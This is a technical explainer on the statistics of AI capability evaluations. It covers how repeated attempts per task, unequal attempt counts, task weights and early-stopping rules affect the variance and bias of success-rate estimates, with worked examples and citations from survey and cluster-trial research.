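# Unequal attempts per task and task weights in AI capability estimates: their design effects and how they combine

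## What does a design effect measure, and why do attempts and weights matter?

A design effect is the variance of an estimate under a given plan for gathering data, divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. Variance measures how widely the estimate would scatter if someone repeated the study many times, and its square root is the standard error. Survey statisticians developed the idea for household surveys, in which interviewers save on travel by questioning several families in the same village. Neighbours tend to be similar, so the tenth family in a village usually adds less information than the first family in a new one.

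AI capability evaluations have the same structure. An evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks, such as fixing a program or breaking into a simulated computer network, and counts the successes. A model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so evaluators often give it several attempts at each task. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a version of the model Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated networks. The model completed the attack in six of its ten attempts on one network and three of its ten on the other. Those twenty attempts give a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds on these two networks, but much less information about how it would do on a third.

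Suppose an evaluator makes a total of 60 attempts across ten tasks. The results are not independent, because attempts at the same task share that task's difficulty, but the textbook standard error for a proportion assumes that they are. The evaluator may also give some tasks more weight because success at them would contribute more to a cyberattack, and some of the 60 attempts then barely affect the final score. The design effect measures how much each of these increases the variance of the estimated score.

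### Attempts, task success rates and correlation

An attempt is one run of a model on one task, scored as success or failure. Other authors call it a "run", "rollout" or "trial". The task success rate, p_i, is the probability that one attempt at task i succeeds. The evaluator does not observe p_i directly, only the share of the n_i valid attempts at the task that succeeded. K is the number of tasks, and N is the total number of attempts.

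How much the attempts at one task overlap as evidence depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, when the tasks are seen as draws from a larger population. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ρ = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

For scores of 0 and 1 with an average success rate μ, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), so ρ is the variance of the p_i divided by μ(1 − μ). It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, in which case a second attempt at any task adds no information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6, so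 ρ is 1/3. A ρ of 0.5 therefore describes a more polarised suite, with many tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never completes.

Real evaluations reach that level. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. They measured correlations of 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across several documents. The correlation depends on both the model and the suite. On the same questions from GAIA's hardest level, ρ was 0.304 for GPT-4o with search and 0.629 for the stronger GPT-5.

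Evaluators should check which ρ their software reports. Many analyse pass/fail results with a logistic model that gives each task its own difficulty, and some packages print a correlation on the model's hidden continuous scale. A design effect requires the correlation between the pass/fail outcomes of two attempts at the same task, as *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* explains for medical data. With an average success rate of one half and normally distributed task difficulties, a hidden-scale correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36 between actual outcomes.

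### The formula for equal attempts

The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. Applied to attempts, the definition is:

design effect = (variance of the estimate) / (variance from N independent, equally weighted attempts)

Here "independent" means that each attempt is at a freshly drawn task, so we compare 60 attempts at ten tasks with one attempt at each of 60 tasks. The effective sample size, N divided by the design effect, is the number of independent attempts that would have given the same precision.

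When every task has the same number of attempts, n, and the same weight, the design effect is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

In the design effect 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the 1 is what an attempt would contribute to the variance on its own. The attempt also shares a fraction ρ of its variance with each of the other n − 1 attempts at the same task, which adds (n − 1)ρ. This shared variance does not average out, because a hard task lowers the scores of all its attempts.

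With six attempts at each of ten tasks and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 60 attempts carry as much information as 60/3.5 = 17.1 independent ones. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. An interval that accounts for the correlation is therefore about 1.9 times as wide here as one that treats the attempts as independent. At the lowest correlation on GAIA, the same 60 attempts would be equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and at the highest, about 12.

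Further attempts at the same tasks help less and less. One task with n attempts is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts, which never exceeds 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, six attempts at one task are worth 1.71 independent attempts, ten are worth 1.82, and a thousand are worth slightly less than 2, so ten tasks can never supply more than 20 effective attempts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports the same ceiling for language models that rate one item repeatedly. On the VerifyBench dataset, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt.

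Household surveys rarely have a ρ as high as 0.5. Kalton and colleagues report correlations near zero for many variables and of about 0.03 to 0.05 for others, although some variables, such as access to a village clinic, have much higher ones. A survey with six households per village and a ρ of 0.05 has a design effect of 1.25. An analyst might be able to ignore an effect that small, but not the effect of a ρ of 0.5 in an AI evaluation.

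Researchers already use the formula in AI experiments. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to repeated pairs of runs on the same task. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite it as one reason for analysing results by item. They also cite an older name, "sacrificial pseudoreplication", for the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent replicates.

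It is easy to treat repeated runs as independent by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, but later in the same paper they correctly split the variance into a part between tasks and a part within them. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.5, the two standard errors differ by a factor of 5.7. The mistake also affects how many trials a safety test needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that it takes 138 harmless responses to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200. That result assumes approximately independent trials, and 138 attempts at a handful of tasks do not meet that condition.

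### Three scores from the same attempts

A design effect belongs to a particular estimate, so the evaluator first has to decide exactly what quantity the score should measure. Statisticians call this the estimand. Three estimands are common for repeated attempts.

The pooled rate is all successes divided by all attempts, so each task counts in proportion to its number of attempts. The equal-task average is the mean of the observed task success rates, so each task counts equally. For a weighted average, the evaluator gives task i a weight W_i, and the weights sum to 1. A threat-relevance weight is set by how much success at the task would contribute to a specified harm.

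Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at task A. It completes only 2 attempts at task B, because the other runs crashed, and fails both. The evaluator considers B three times as relevant to the threat as A.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 8 successes / 12 attempts | 67% |
| Equal-task average | (80% + 0%) / 2 | 40% |
| Weighted average | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0% | 20% |

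The scores in all three rows are averages of the same two observed rates, 80% and 0%, with different weights. The pooled rate weights each task by its share of the attempts, n_i/N. The evaluator didn't choose these weights, because it was crashed runs that gave task A five times the influence of task B.

Medical statisticians know the problem from trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 patients, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per patient and 3 per cluster. Either can be the right answer. A health ministry that wants to know the effect on its population needs the patient average, because large hospitals treat more people.

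That defence of pooling seldom carries over to AI tasks. Pooling gives a task with ten attempts five times the weight of a task with two, but the number of attempts reflects a budget, a time limit or a server failure, not how common the task is in the world. An evaluator who wants each task to count once should average by task. Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this by default. According to AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, it takes the mean over repeated runs and then aggregates across tasks. If every task has the same number of attempts, the pooled rate equals the equal-task average.

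### Claims about the suite and claims about a population

Precision also depends on which tasks the evaluator means the score to describe. A fixed-suite claim concerns only the tested tasks, so if the evaluator reran the same ten, only the luck of individual attempts would change the score. A claim about the population of tasks that the ten stand for must also allow for the choice of tasks, because ten others might have been easier or harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew this distinction in *New Report* in February 2026, using the names "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and noted that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. In the balanced design with ρ at 0.5 and an average success rate of one half, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for a fixed-suite claim and 12.1 points for a population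 claim. The naive formula gives 6.5 points, which is too large for the first and far too small for the second. More attempts per task shrink the fixed-suite error towards zero, but six sevenths of the population variance comes from the choice of tasks, and only new tasks reduce that part. For a related problem, classifying texts, Anglin suggests asking whether anyone will apply the result beyond the material at hand. For a dangerous-capability evaluation the answer is nearly always yes, since an attacker will not confine a model to the ten tasks in the suite. The population is an assumed one, which Miller calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". People who build such suites usually pick tasks by hand, so the population standard error describes how much tasks of this kind vary but does not account for bias in that selection.

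The design effect 1 + (n − 1)ρ applies to claims about the population of tasks. For a fixed suite, each task's success probability p_i is a constant and attempts at the task are independent given p_i, so ρ does not add to the variance.

### The ten-task example

The balanced benchmark has ten equally weighted tasks with six attempts each, which gives a design effect of 3.5 and an effective sample size of 17.1. Two variations on it keep the same ten tasks, 60 attempts and ρ of 0.5.

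In the first, five tasks have 10 attempts each and five have 2, as might happen if half of the tasks crashed or hit a time limit. The five tasks with 10 attempts then get 83% of the weight in the pooled rate, but only half in the equal-task average. Both scores are less precise than in the balanced design, and a version of the formula for unequal attempts gives the loss of precision.

In the second, the evaluator adds threat-relevance weights. Two tasks weigh 0.25 each and the other eight weigh 0.0625 each, so the first two carry half of the total weight. The Kish weighting effect, 1 + CV², is the usual measure of how much unequal weights increase the variance of the score. CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

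A single attempt affects the weighted score more when a heavily weighted task has few attempts. In the balanced design, one attempt that changes from failure to success raises the score by 1.7 percentage points. The same change raises the weighted score by 2.5 points on a heavy task with 10 attempts, and by 12.5 points on a heavy task with only 2.

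## How much precision is lost when tasks get different numbers of attempts?

In the first variation on the ten-task example, five tasks have ten attempts each and the other five have two. How much precision this costs, compared with six attempts at every task, depends on whether the evaluator pools the attempts or averages by task. The formulas for both scores assume that the number of attempts has nothing to do with the results, as when a server crashes at random. (If runs stop because of how the model is doing, the score may be biased as well as imprecise.)

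### The pooled rate

Let σ² stand for μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single attempt. Two attempts at the same task have a covariance of ρσ², and attempts at different tasks have none. The number of successes at task i therefore has a variance of

n_iσ² + n_i(n_i − 1)ρσ²

The first term is the attempts' own variance. The second comes from the n_i(n_i − 1) pairs that they form, if we count each pair in both orders. To get the variance of the pooled rate, we add up these variances over all tasks and divide by N²:

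variance of the pooled rate = (σ²/N) × [1 + (n′ − 1)ρ], where n′ = Σn_i² / Σn_i

The mean of N independent attempts would have variance σ²/N, so the design effect is 1 + (n′ − 1)ρ. This is the formula for equal attempts with n′ in place of n. Kalton and colleagues credit it to a 1980 paper by the statistician D. Holt.

The quantity n′ is also an average number of attempts per task, but it averages over attempts instead of tasks. In the example, 50 of the 60 attempts are on tasks with ten attempts each, and the other 10 are on tasks with two each. So n′ is (50 × 10 + 10 × 2)/60 = 8.67, while the average over tasks is 6. The design effect is 1 + 7.67 × 0.5 = 4.83, so the 60 attempts give as much precision as 12.4 independent ones, compared with 17.1 in the balanced design.

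Chromy (2014), in *Modeling Cluster Design Effects When Cluster Sizes Vary*, rewrites n′ in a form that is easier to use for planning:

n′ = (mean n) × (1 + CV²)

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of the numbers of attempts. In the example their standard deviation is 4 and their mean is 6, so CV is 0.67, CV² is 0.44 and n′ is again 8.67. This formula uses the standard deviation calculated with K as the divisor. Many software packages use K − 1 by default, which would give a design effect of 4.98 here.

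Chromy tests the formula on an extreme case, a survey with 400 clusters, of which 100 have 12 observations each and 300 have none. The mean cluster size is 3 and CV² is 3, so n′ is 12, the same as if we ignored the empty clusters. Using the mean of 3 in place of n′ would give a design effect of 1 + 2ρ instead of 1 + 11ρ.

Tasks with many attempts dominate the variance of the pooled rate because the formula squares n_i. A task with ten attempts has five times the weight of a task with two, so its difficulty adds 25 times as much to the variance. The five large tasks account for 500 of the 520 in Σn_i², or 96% of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. That part of the variance is as large as it would be with K/(1 + CV²) = 6.9 equally weighted tasks, so the imbalance increases it about as much as removing three of ten equally weighted tasks would.

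As a result, more data can make the pooled rate less precise. Suppose the evaluator runs another ten attempts at each of the five large tasks, for a total of 110. The effective sample size falls from 12.4 to 11.4, because the extra attempts give still more weight to the same five tasks. Deleting data could even help. If the evaluator deleted 40 of the original 60 attempts, keeping two at each task, the remaining 20 would be worth 13.3 independent attempts. Kerry and Bland (2001), in *Unequal cluster sizes for trials in English and Welsh general practice*, found the same effect in medical trials that assign whole practices to a treatment. When practices had many participants and the analysis weighted them by size, recruiting more patients in the large practices reduced the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

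### Can the evaluator just use the average number of attempts?

A common shortcut is to use the average number of attempts as n in 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For the example this gives 3.5, as if the design were balanced. Kalton and colleagues accept the shortcut when cluster sizes vary little. They also give an example where sizes vary more, in which a survey interviews 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households in five areas, with a ρ of 0.05. The average is 20 and n′ is 26, so the shortcut gives a design effect of 1.95 instead of the correct 2.25 and understates the variance by 13%.

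That error is small but grows with ρ. With the same five cluster sizes and a ρ of 0.5, the shortcut gives a design effect of 10.5 and the correct formula gives 13.5. In general, the correct design effect exceeds the shortcut by (mean n) × CV² × ρ, and the ratio of the correct value to the shortcut rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to 1 + CV² when ρ is 1. Chromy concludes that the shortcut is nearly right if either ρ or the CV is close to zero. Chromy's table of examples stops at a ρ of 0.20, below every correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA and FRAMES.

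In 2026 Anglin still wrote, citing Kish's 1965 book, that the average cluster size "provides a reasonable approximation" when sizes are unequal. Anglin's own simulations could hardly have revealed a problem. Each simulated person had either about 3 texts with a standard deviation of 1, or about 30 with a standard deviation of 5, so the CVs were only about 0.33 and 0.17. With ρ at about 0.1, the correct variance is less than 3% larger than the variance from the shortcut.

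In the ten-task example, the actual variance is 38% larger than the shortcut gives. A standard error from the shortcut would therefore be 15% too small, and a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 90% of the time, even if the evaluator knew ρ exactly and the score were normally distributed.

Eldridge, Ashby and Kerry concluded in 2006 that trial designers can ignore unequal cluster sizes when their CV is below 0.23, according to *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a review of 79 papers. Below that threshold, the correct variance is at most about 5% larger than the shortcut's, whatever the value of ρ, because 0.23² is 0.053. The rule is therefore usable for AI evaluations too. If five tasks have seven attempts each and five have five, the CV is 0.17 and the design effect of the pooled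 rate is only slightly higher, at 3.58 instead of 3.5.

But the threshold is easy to exceed when tasks get few attempts. If 60 attempts landed on ten tasks at random, the CV would typically be about 0.39, and the design effect about 3.95. Once the runs are finished, evaluators have little reason to use the shortcut, because their logs contain the actual counts. It is more defensible at the planning stage, when nobody knows which runs will crash.

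### The equal-task average

An evaluator who averages by task avoids giving extra weight to the large tasks, but pays for it elsewhere, since the success rates of the small tasks are noisy. The observed success rate at task i has a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n_i]

Only the second part, the luck of individual attempts, shrinks as n_i grows. When ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ² for a task with ten attempts and 0.75σ² for a task with two. The variance with two attempts is only about a third higher because, at this ρ, most of the variance in both cases comes from the choice of task.

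The equal-task average adds up K such rates and divides by K, so its variance is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/h] / K

where h is the harmonic mean of the numbers of attempts, that is, K divided by the sum of the 1/n_i. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and small values pull it down strongly. For five tens and five twos it is 3.33, against an ordinary mean of 6. The variance is then σ² × (0.5 + 0.5/3.33)/10 = 0.065σ². Multiplying by N/σ² gives a design effect of 3.9, so the 60 attempts are worth 15.4 independent ones.

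The imbalance therefore reduces the effective sample size by 10% for the equal-task average and by 28% for the pooled rate. With an average success rate of one half, the standard errors are 12.7 and 14.2 percentage points, compared with 12.1 in the balanced design. Unlike the pooled rate, the equal-task average never becomes less precise when the evaluator adds attempts. The extra 50 attempts at the large tasks would raise its effective sample size, but only from 15.4 to 15.7.

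### When pooling is more precise

The ranking changes when ρ is lower. If ρ were 0, all attempts would be independent, and the pooled rate would be the best score because it weights them equally. The equal-task average would give too much weight to the few attempts at the small tasks, so 60 attempts would give only as much precision as 33 equally weighted ones.

For the ten-task example, the design effect of the pooled rate is 1 + 7.67ρ and that of the equal-task average is 1.8 + 4.2ρ. They are equal when ρ is 0.8/3.47, or about 0.23. The rule about the CV uses the same number by coincidence. The table shows how many independent attempts the 60 attempts are worth at several correlations. The minimum-variance column uses the most precise weighting possible for these attempts.

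| ρ | Pooled rate | Equal-task average | Minimum-variance weights | Six attempts at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.23 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 27.9 |
| 0.30 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 24.0 |
| 0.50 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| 0.77 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

The first row is typical of household surveys, where pooling is clearly better at these cluster sizes. The last three rows span the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, and in that range the equal-task average is better.

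The crossing point depends on how the attempts are spread, but we can put a limit on it. Subtracting one variance from the other gives

pooled variance − equal-task variance = (σ²/N²) × Σ (n_i − mean n)² × [ρ − (1 − ρ)/n_i]

The bracket is positive for a task whenever ρ is greater than 1/(1 + n_i). If it is positive for the task with the fewest attempts, it is positive for every task, and the equal-task average must be the more precise score. The equal-task average is therefore more precise at any ρ above 0.2 when every task has at least four valid attempts, above one third when every task has at least two, and above one half even if some tasks have only one.

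In an AI evaluation, pooling could still be more precise mainly when some tasks have only one attempt. If five tasks had eleven attempts and five had one, the pooled rate would be more precise for any ρ below 0.35, though only slightly at a ρ of 0.3. Even then, the evaluator would have to want each task's weight to depend on how many of its runs crashed.

For a fixed-suite claim, where only the luck of individual attempts matters, the standard error of the equal-task average rises from 4.6 percentage points in the balanced design to 6.1 in the unequal one. This is a larger relative increase than for a claim about the population. The pooled rate keeps its standard error of 4.6 points, but it now estimates the wrong quantity, an average in which five of the ten tasks have 83% of the weight. Even if the crashes were random, the tasks with more attempts in a particular suite will usually be somewhat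 easier or harder than those with fewer. With ρ at 0.5 and an average success rate of one half, the typical gap between this average and the equal-task average is about 7.5 points. That is larger than either standard error, and more attempts in the same proportions would not reduce it.

### Minimum-variance weights

An evaluator who cares only about precision can do better than both scores. When several independent estimates have the same expected value, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each in proportion to the inverse of its variance. For the observed task success rates, this gives

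W_i proportional to n_i / [1 + (n_i − 1)ρ]

The expression on the right is the number of independent attempts equivalent to n_i attempts at one task. At a ρ of 0.5, it is 1.82 for a task with ten attempts and 1.33 for a task with two. The effective sample size of the weighted score is the sum of these numbers over the ten tasks, or 15.8. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the corresponding design effect as N divided by this sum, which is 3.81 here.

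When ρ is 0, the best weights are proportional to n_i, which gives the pooled rate. When ρ is 1, a second attempt at a task adds nothing, so the best weights are equal and give the equal-task average. At ρ = 0.5 the weights are already close to equal, with 11.5% for each large task and 8.5% for each small one. They therefore improve little on the equal-task average, and are worth 15.8 independent attempts against its 15.4. The gain is largest near the crossing point, where the best weights are worth 24.4 independent attempts and each of the simpler scores is worth 21.7.

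Minimum-variance weights assume that all tasks come from one population and that the number of attempts at a task gives no information about its difficulty. Under these assumptions, every set of weights estimates the same average, so the evaluator can choose the most precise one. This doesn't hold for a fixed suite, where changing the weights changes the quantity that the score estimates. The formula also assumes a single ρ for all tasks, which the evaluator has to estimate, often from as few as ten tasks. An error in ρ has little effect on the precision of the weighted average. If the true ρ is 0.5 and the evaluator uses 0.3 or 0.7, the effective sample size is still 15.5 or 15.7. The error has a much larger effect on the standard error that the evaluator reports. For the equal-task average in this example, an evaluator who believed that ρ was 0.3 would report an effective sample size of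 19.6 instead of 15.4.

For most capability evaluations, the equal-task average therefore seems the better default. It loses only 2% of the effective sample size in the example, its weights don't require an estimate of ρ, and readers can interpret it without knowing which runs crashed. A mixed model, which treats each task as a random draw, usually applies weights close to the minimum-variance ones automatically, so an average from such a model may weight tasks unequally.

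### Evidence from medical trials

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, because the hospitals, schools and practices in a cluster trial nearly always differ in size. Kerry and Bland compared equal weights, size weights and minimum-variance weights, using the sizes of general practices in England and Wales in 1997. They found that minimum-variance weights improved on equal weights particularly when clusters were small, and on size weights particularly when clusters were large. When clusters are large, most of the variance in a cluster's mean comes from which cluster was chosen, even at a low ρ, so the best weights are nearly equal. An AI task with a handful of attempts and a ρ of 0.5 resembles a large medical cluster in this respect.

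With efficient weights, unequal numbers of attempts per task cause only a modest loss of efficiency. Van Breukelen and colleagues (2007), in *Relative efficiency of unequal versus equal cluster sizes*, concluded that the loss rarely exceeds 10% and that sampling 11% more clusters (here, tasks) makes up for it. Zhan and colleagues report a rule from the same work that efficiency relative to equal sizes should not fall below 1 − CV²/4. In the ten-task example, that minimum is 89% and the actual efficiency is 92%, so one more task with a similar number of attempts would roughly restore the lost precision.

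However, the rule comes from an approximation, and the later work that Zhan and colleagues describe mainly considered clusters averaging 20 to 55 people. With only six attempts per task, the rule can slightly understate the loss. At a ρ of 0.18, efficiency in the example would be 87%, below the rule's minimum. More importantly, the 10% figure applies only to efficient weights, and an evaluator who pooled the attempts instead would lose 28%.

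Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006), in *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, simulated severe imbalance in cluster size. In one scenario, a trial had ten clusters in each arm, a ρ of 0.02 and enough patients for 80% power if all clusters were the same size. When they assigned patients to clusters at random, power stayed at 80%. When 20% of the clusters had 80% of the patients, power fell to 62%, even though the analysis used a mixed model. The false positive rate also rose from the intended 5% to 9%, so the model's standard errors were too small as well. The random assignment case is a weak guide to AI evaluations, because the clusters averaged 63 patients and their sizes had a CV of only about 0.12. The severe case is closer to a suite in which a few cheap tasks received most of the attempts.

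The same simulations suggest that an unequal design is more sensitive to a wrong guess of ρ. Guittet and colleagues simulated a trial with 20 clusters per arm, planned for 80% power on the assumption that ρ was 0.005. When ρ was really 0.015, power fell to 75% with equal cluster sizes and to 68% with the severe imbalance, even though they had already enlarged the trial to allow for the unequal sizes.

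Most of this research used correlations far below those of AI evaluations. *Comparison of empirical study power in sample size calculation approaches* (Mukaka and Moulton, 2016) is an exception, with ρ varied from 0.1 to 0.7. Mukaka and Moulton drew cluster sizes evenly between 10 and 100, which gives a CV of 0.47. They planned each trial for 80% power with three formulas, one using the average cluster size, one the harmonic mean and one the CV² term. They then simulated each design 20,000 times and analysed the results in several ways.

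The right formula depended on the analysis. For methods that treat every patient equally, as the pooled rate treats attempts, the CV² formula gave the planned 80% power, while the other two gave only about 70% to 76%. For methods that weight clusters more efficiently, the harmonic-mean formula gave about 80%, the average-size formula fell short by a point or two, and the CV² formula made trials larger than necessary, with 85% to 87% power. This agrees with the algebra, so the evaluator should choose the score first and then use the design effect for that score.

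Both the harmonic mean and the minimum-variance weights require at least one valid attempt per task. A task without any has no observed success rate, so it drops out of the average and reduces K. Kerry and Bland found that when practices recruited few participants each, the practices that recruited nobody caused a greater loss of power than the variation in size among the rest. The same holds in the ten-task example. If two of the small tasks each lose both attempts, only 4 of the 60 attempts are gone, but the effective sample size of the equal-task average falls from 15.4 to 12.8. An evaluator with a little budget left after a round of crashes should therefore spend it first on tasks that have no valid attempts. Two new attempts at each of those two tasks would restore the effective sample size to 15.4, whereas four more attempts at the large tasks would add less than 0.1.

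## What if the number of attempts depends on how the runs went?

Five tasks may have ten attempts each and five others only two because a server crashed at random. The same counts can also arise if the evaluator stopped each task at the model's first success, which came on the second attempt for five of them. The design effect of the equal-task average is 3.9 in both cases because the counts are the same. But in the second case, the five short tasks all show a 50% success rate because the evaluator stopped on a success, and further attempts would probably have lowered that rate.

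A design effect corrects the variance of a score but not its bias, which is the difference between the true value and the average score over many repetitions of the study. The score's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and adding tasks shrinks only the variance.

### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may stop at the first success or after, say, ten attempts. Suppose half of the tasks in a large population have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, so the true mean is 30%.

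If the first success comes at attempt j, the observed success rate is 1/j. The expected observed rate for a task with success rate p is therefore

Σ (1/j) × p(1 − p)^(j − 1), for j from 1 to 10

This is 0.69 for the easier tasks and 0.24 for the harder ones, so the equal-task average tends to 46% as the number of tasks grows. This average is too high because a task solved on the first attempt scores 100%, and the evaluator never makes the further attempts that would lower that score.

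The pooled rate tends to 19%, which is too low. Pooling is harmless among tasks of one kind, because every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before it. But the harder tasks use 6.5 attempts on average and the easier ones only 2.0, so the harder tasks get 77% of the weight. Out of 100 tasks, the model would solve about 30 at the first attempt, about 17 of the remaining 70 at the second (24%), and about 10 of the remaining 53 at the third (19%). By the tenth attempt, almost only hard tasks are left, and the success rate is down to 10%. The pooled rate averages over all these attempts, so the later ones pull it below the first-attempt rate of 30%.

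More tasks make the wrong answer look more certain. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the equal-task average is about 3.8 percentage points, and a typical 95% interval runs from 39% to 54%, well above the true value of 30%.

The bias is so large because the rule can end a task after a single attempt. If the evaluator made five attempts at every task before the rule could apply, the equal-task average would tend to 32% instead of 46%. The bias is even smaller in medical trials that check their results only a few times. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017) reports biases of less than a tenth of a percentage point in simulations with a true rate of 30% and a first check after 100 or 200 observations. An AI evaluator who checks after every attempt cannot rely on that result.

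### Estimates that allow for the rule

Under the rule "stop at the first success, at most ten attempts", only one estimate of a task's success rate is unbiased, and it uses nothing but the first attempt. To see why, write q for 1 − p. Let f_j be the estimate that the evaluator reports after a first success at attempt j, and f_0 the estimate after ten failures. For the estimate to be unbiased, its expected value must equal p:

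f_1(1 − q) + f_2(1 − q)q + … + f_10(1 − q)q⁹ + f_0q¹⁰ = 1 − q

This has to hold for every q, so each power of q must have the same coefficient on both sides. The constant term gives f_1 = 1. The coefficient of q gives f_2 − f_1 = −1, so f_2 = 0. The higher powers give f_3 = f_2, f_4 = f_3 and so on, so all later estimates are also 0. The evaluator must therefore report 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise.

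The average of the first attempts is the better score here, even though it uses only ten of the about 43 attempts a ten-task suite would take. With ten tasks drawn at random from this population, its typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 14.5 percentage points, compared with 20.4 points for the equal-task average of all attempts.

Waiting for more than one success allows a better estimate. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed such a method for counting blood cells. A fixed sample size is awkward when nobody knows the rate in advance, as Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, explained. A count of 1,000 cells gives a common type as 20 ± 1.3%, which is more precision than most purposes need. It gives a rare type as 1 ± 0.31%, which does not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. Haldane's alternative was to continue until a chosen number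 of the rare cells had turned up. If the r-th success comes at attempt n, and r is at least 2, then

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, as Haldane proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945). If the second success comes at the fifth attempt, for example, the estimate is 1/4 and not 2/5. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √r when successes are rare, so ten successes give the rate to within about a third of its value, however small it is.

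The proof uses the probability that the r-th success comes at attempt n, which is C(n − 1, r − 1)p^r q^(n − r), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this probability by the estimate, (r − 1)/(n − 1), turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). Taking out one factor of p leaves the probability that success number r − 1 comes at attempt n − 1. These probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value of the estimate is p.

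Girshick, Mosteller and Savage generalised the idea in 1946 to any stopping rule that is certain to end. Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020) review the theory in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*. The estimate is the share of orders beginning with a success, among all the orders of successes and failures that could have led to the observed totals under the rule. The first attempt is itself an unbiased estimate, and all orders with the same totals are equally likely, so averaging the first attempt over them keeps the mean and removes some of the noise. When the rule is to stop at the first success, each result has only one possible order, so averaging removes no noise. For a broad class of rules, this share is the only bounded unbiased estimate, according to *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation* (2011), which extends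 a 1947 result by Savage.

Counting the orders also shows how to add a limit on attempts to Haldane's rule. If a task reaches its r-th success on attempt n, with r at least 2, the estimate is still (r − 1)/(n − 1). If it reaches the limit first, the estimate is the ordinary share of successes.

### Stopping after failures

Evaluators also save money by giving up on tasks that look hopeless. Suppose an evaluator makes three attempts at each task, abandons it if all three fail, and otherwise continues to ten. The equal-task average is then too low, because an abandoned task counts as 0% even though some of the seven missing attempts might have succeeded. The pooled rate is too high, because harder tasks tend to get fewer attempts.

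A more balanced variant is to skip the remaining attempts at a task once the model has answered it consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, lists this among the common uses of the feature. The table applies all three rules to the same population of tasks, half with a success rate of 0.5 and half with 0.1.

| Rule | Equal-task average | Pooled rate | Average attempts per task |
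|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at every task | 30% | 30% | 10 |
| Stop at the first success, at most ten | 46% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Stop if the first three attempts all fail, otherwise ten | 25% | 36% | 7.0 |
| Stop if the first three attempts all agree, otherwise ten | 27% | 35% | 6.6 |

Stopping on agreement pushes every observed rate towards 0% or 100%. These errors cancel in a suite whose success rates are spread evenly around 50%, but not in a suite of mostly hard tasks. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities tend to build suites of the second kind. For a task with a success rate of 10%, the expected observed rate is only 5%.

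The simplest remedy is to score only the attempts that the plan guaranteed, here the first three at each task. Their average is unbiased. An unbiased estimate that uses all the attempts can look odd. If the evaluator stops when the first three attempts all fail, a task with one success in ten attempts gets an estimate of 1/3 rather than 1/10, because that success must have come in the first three.

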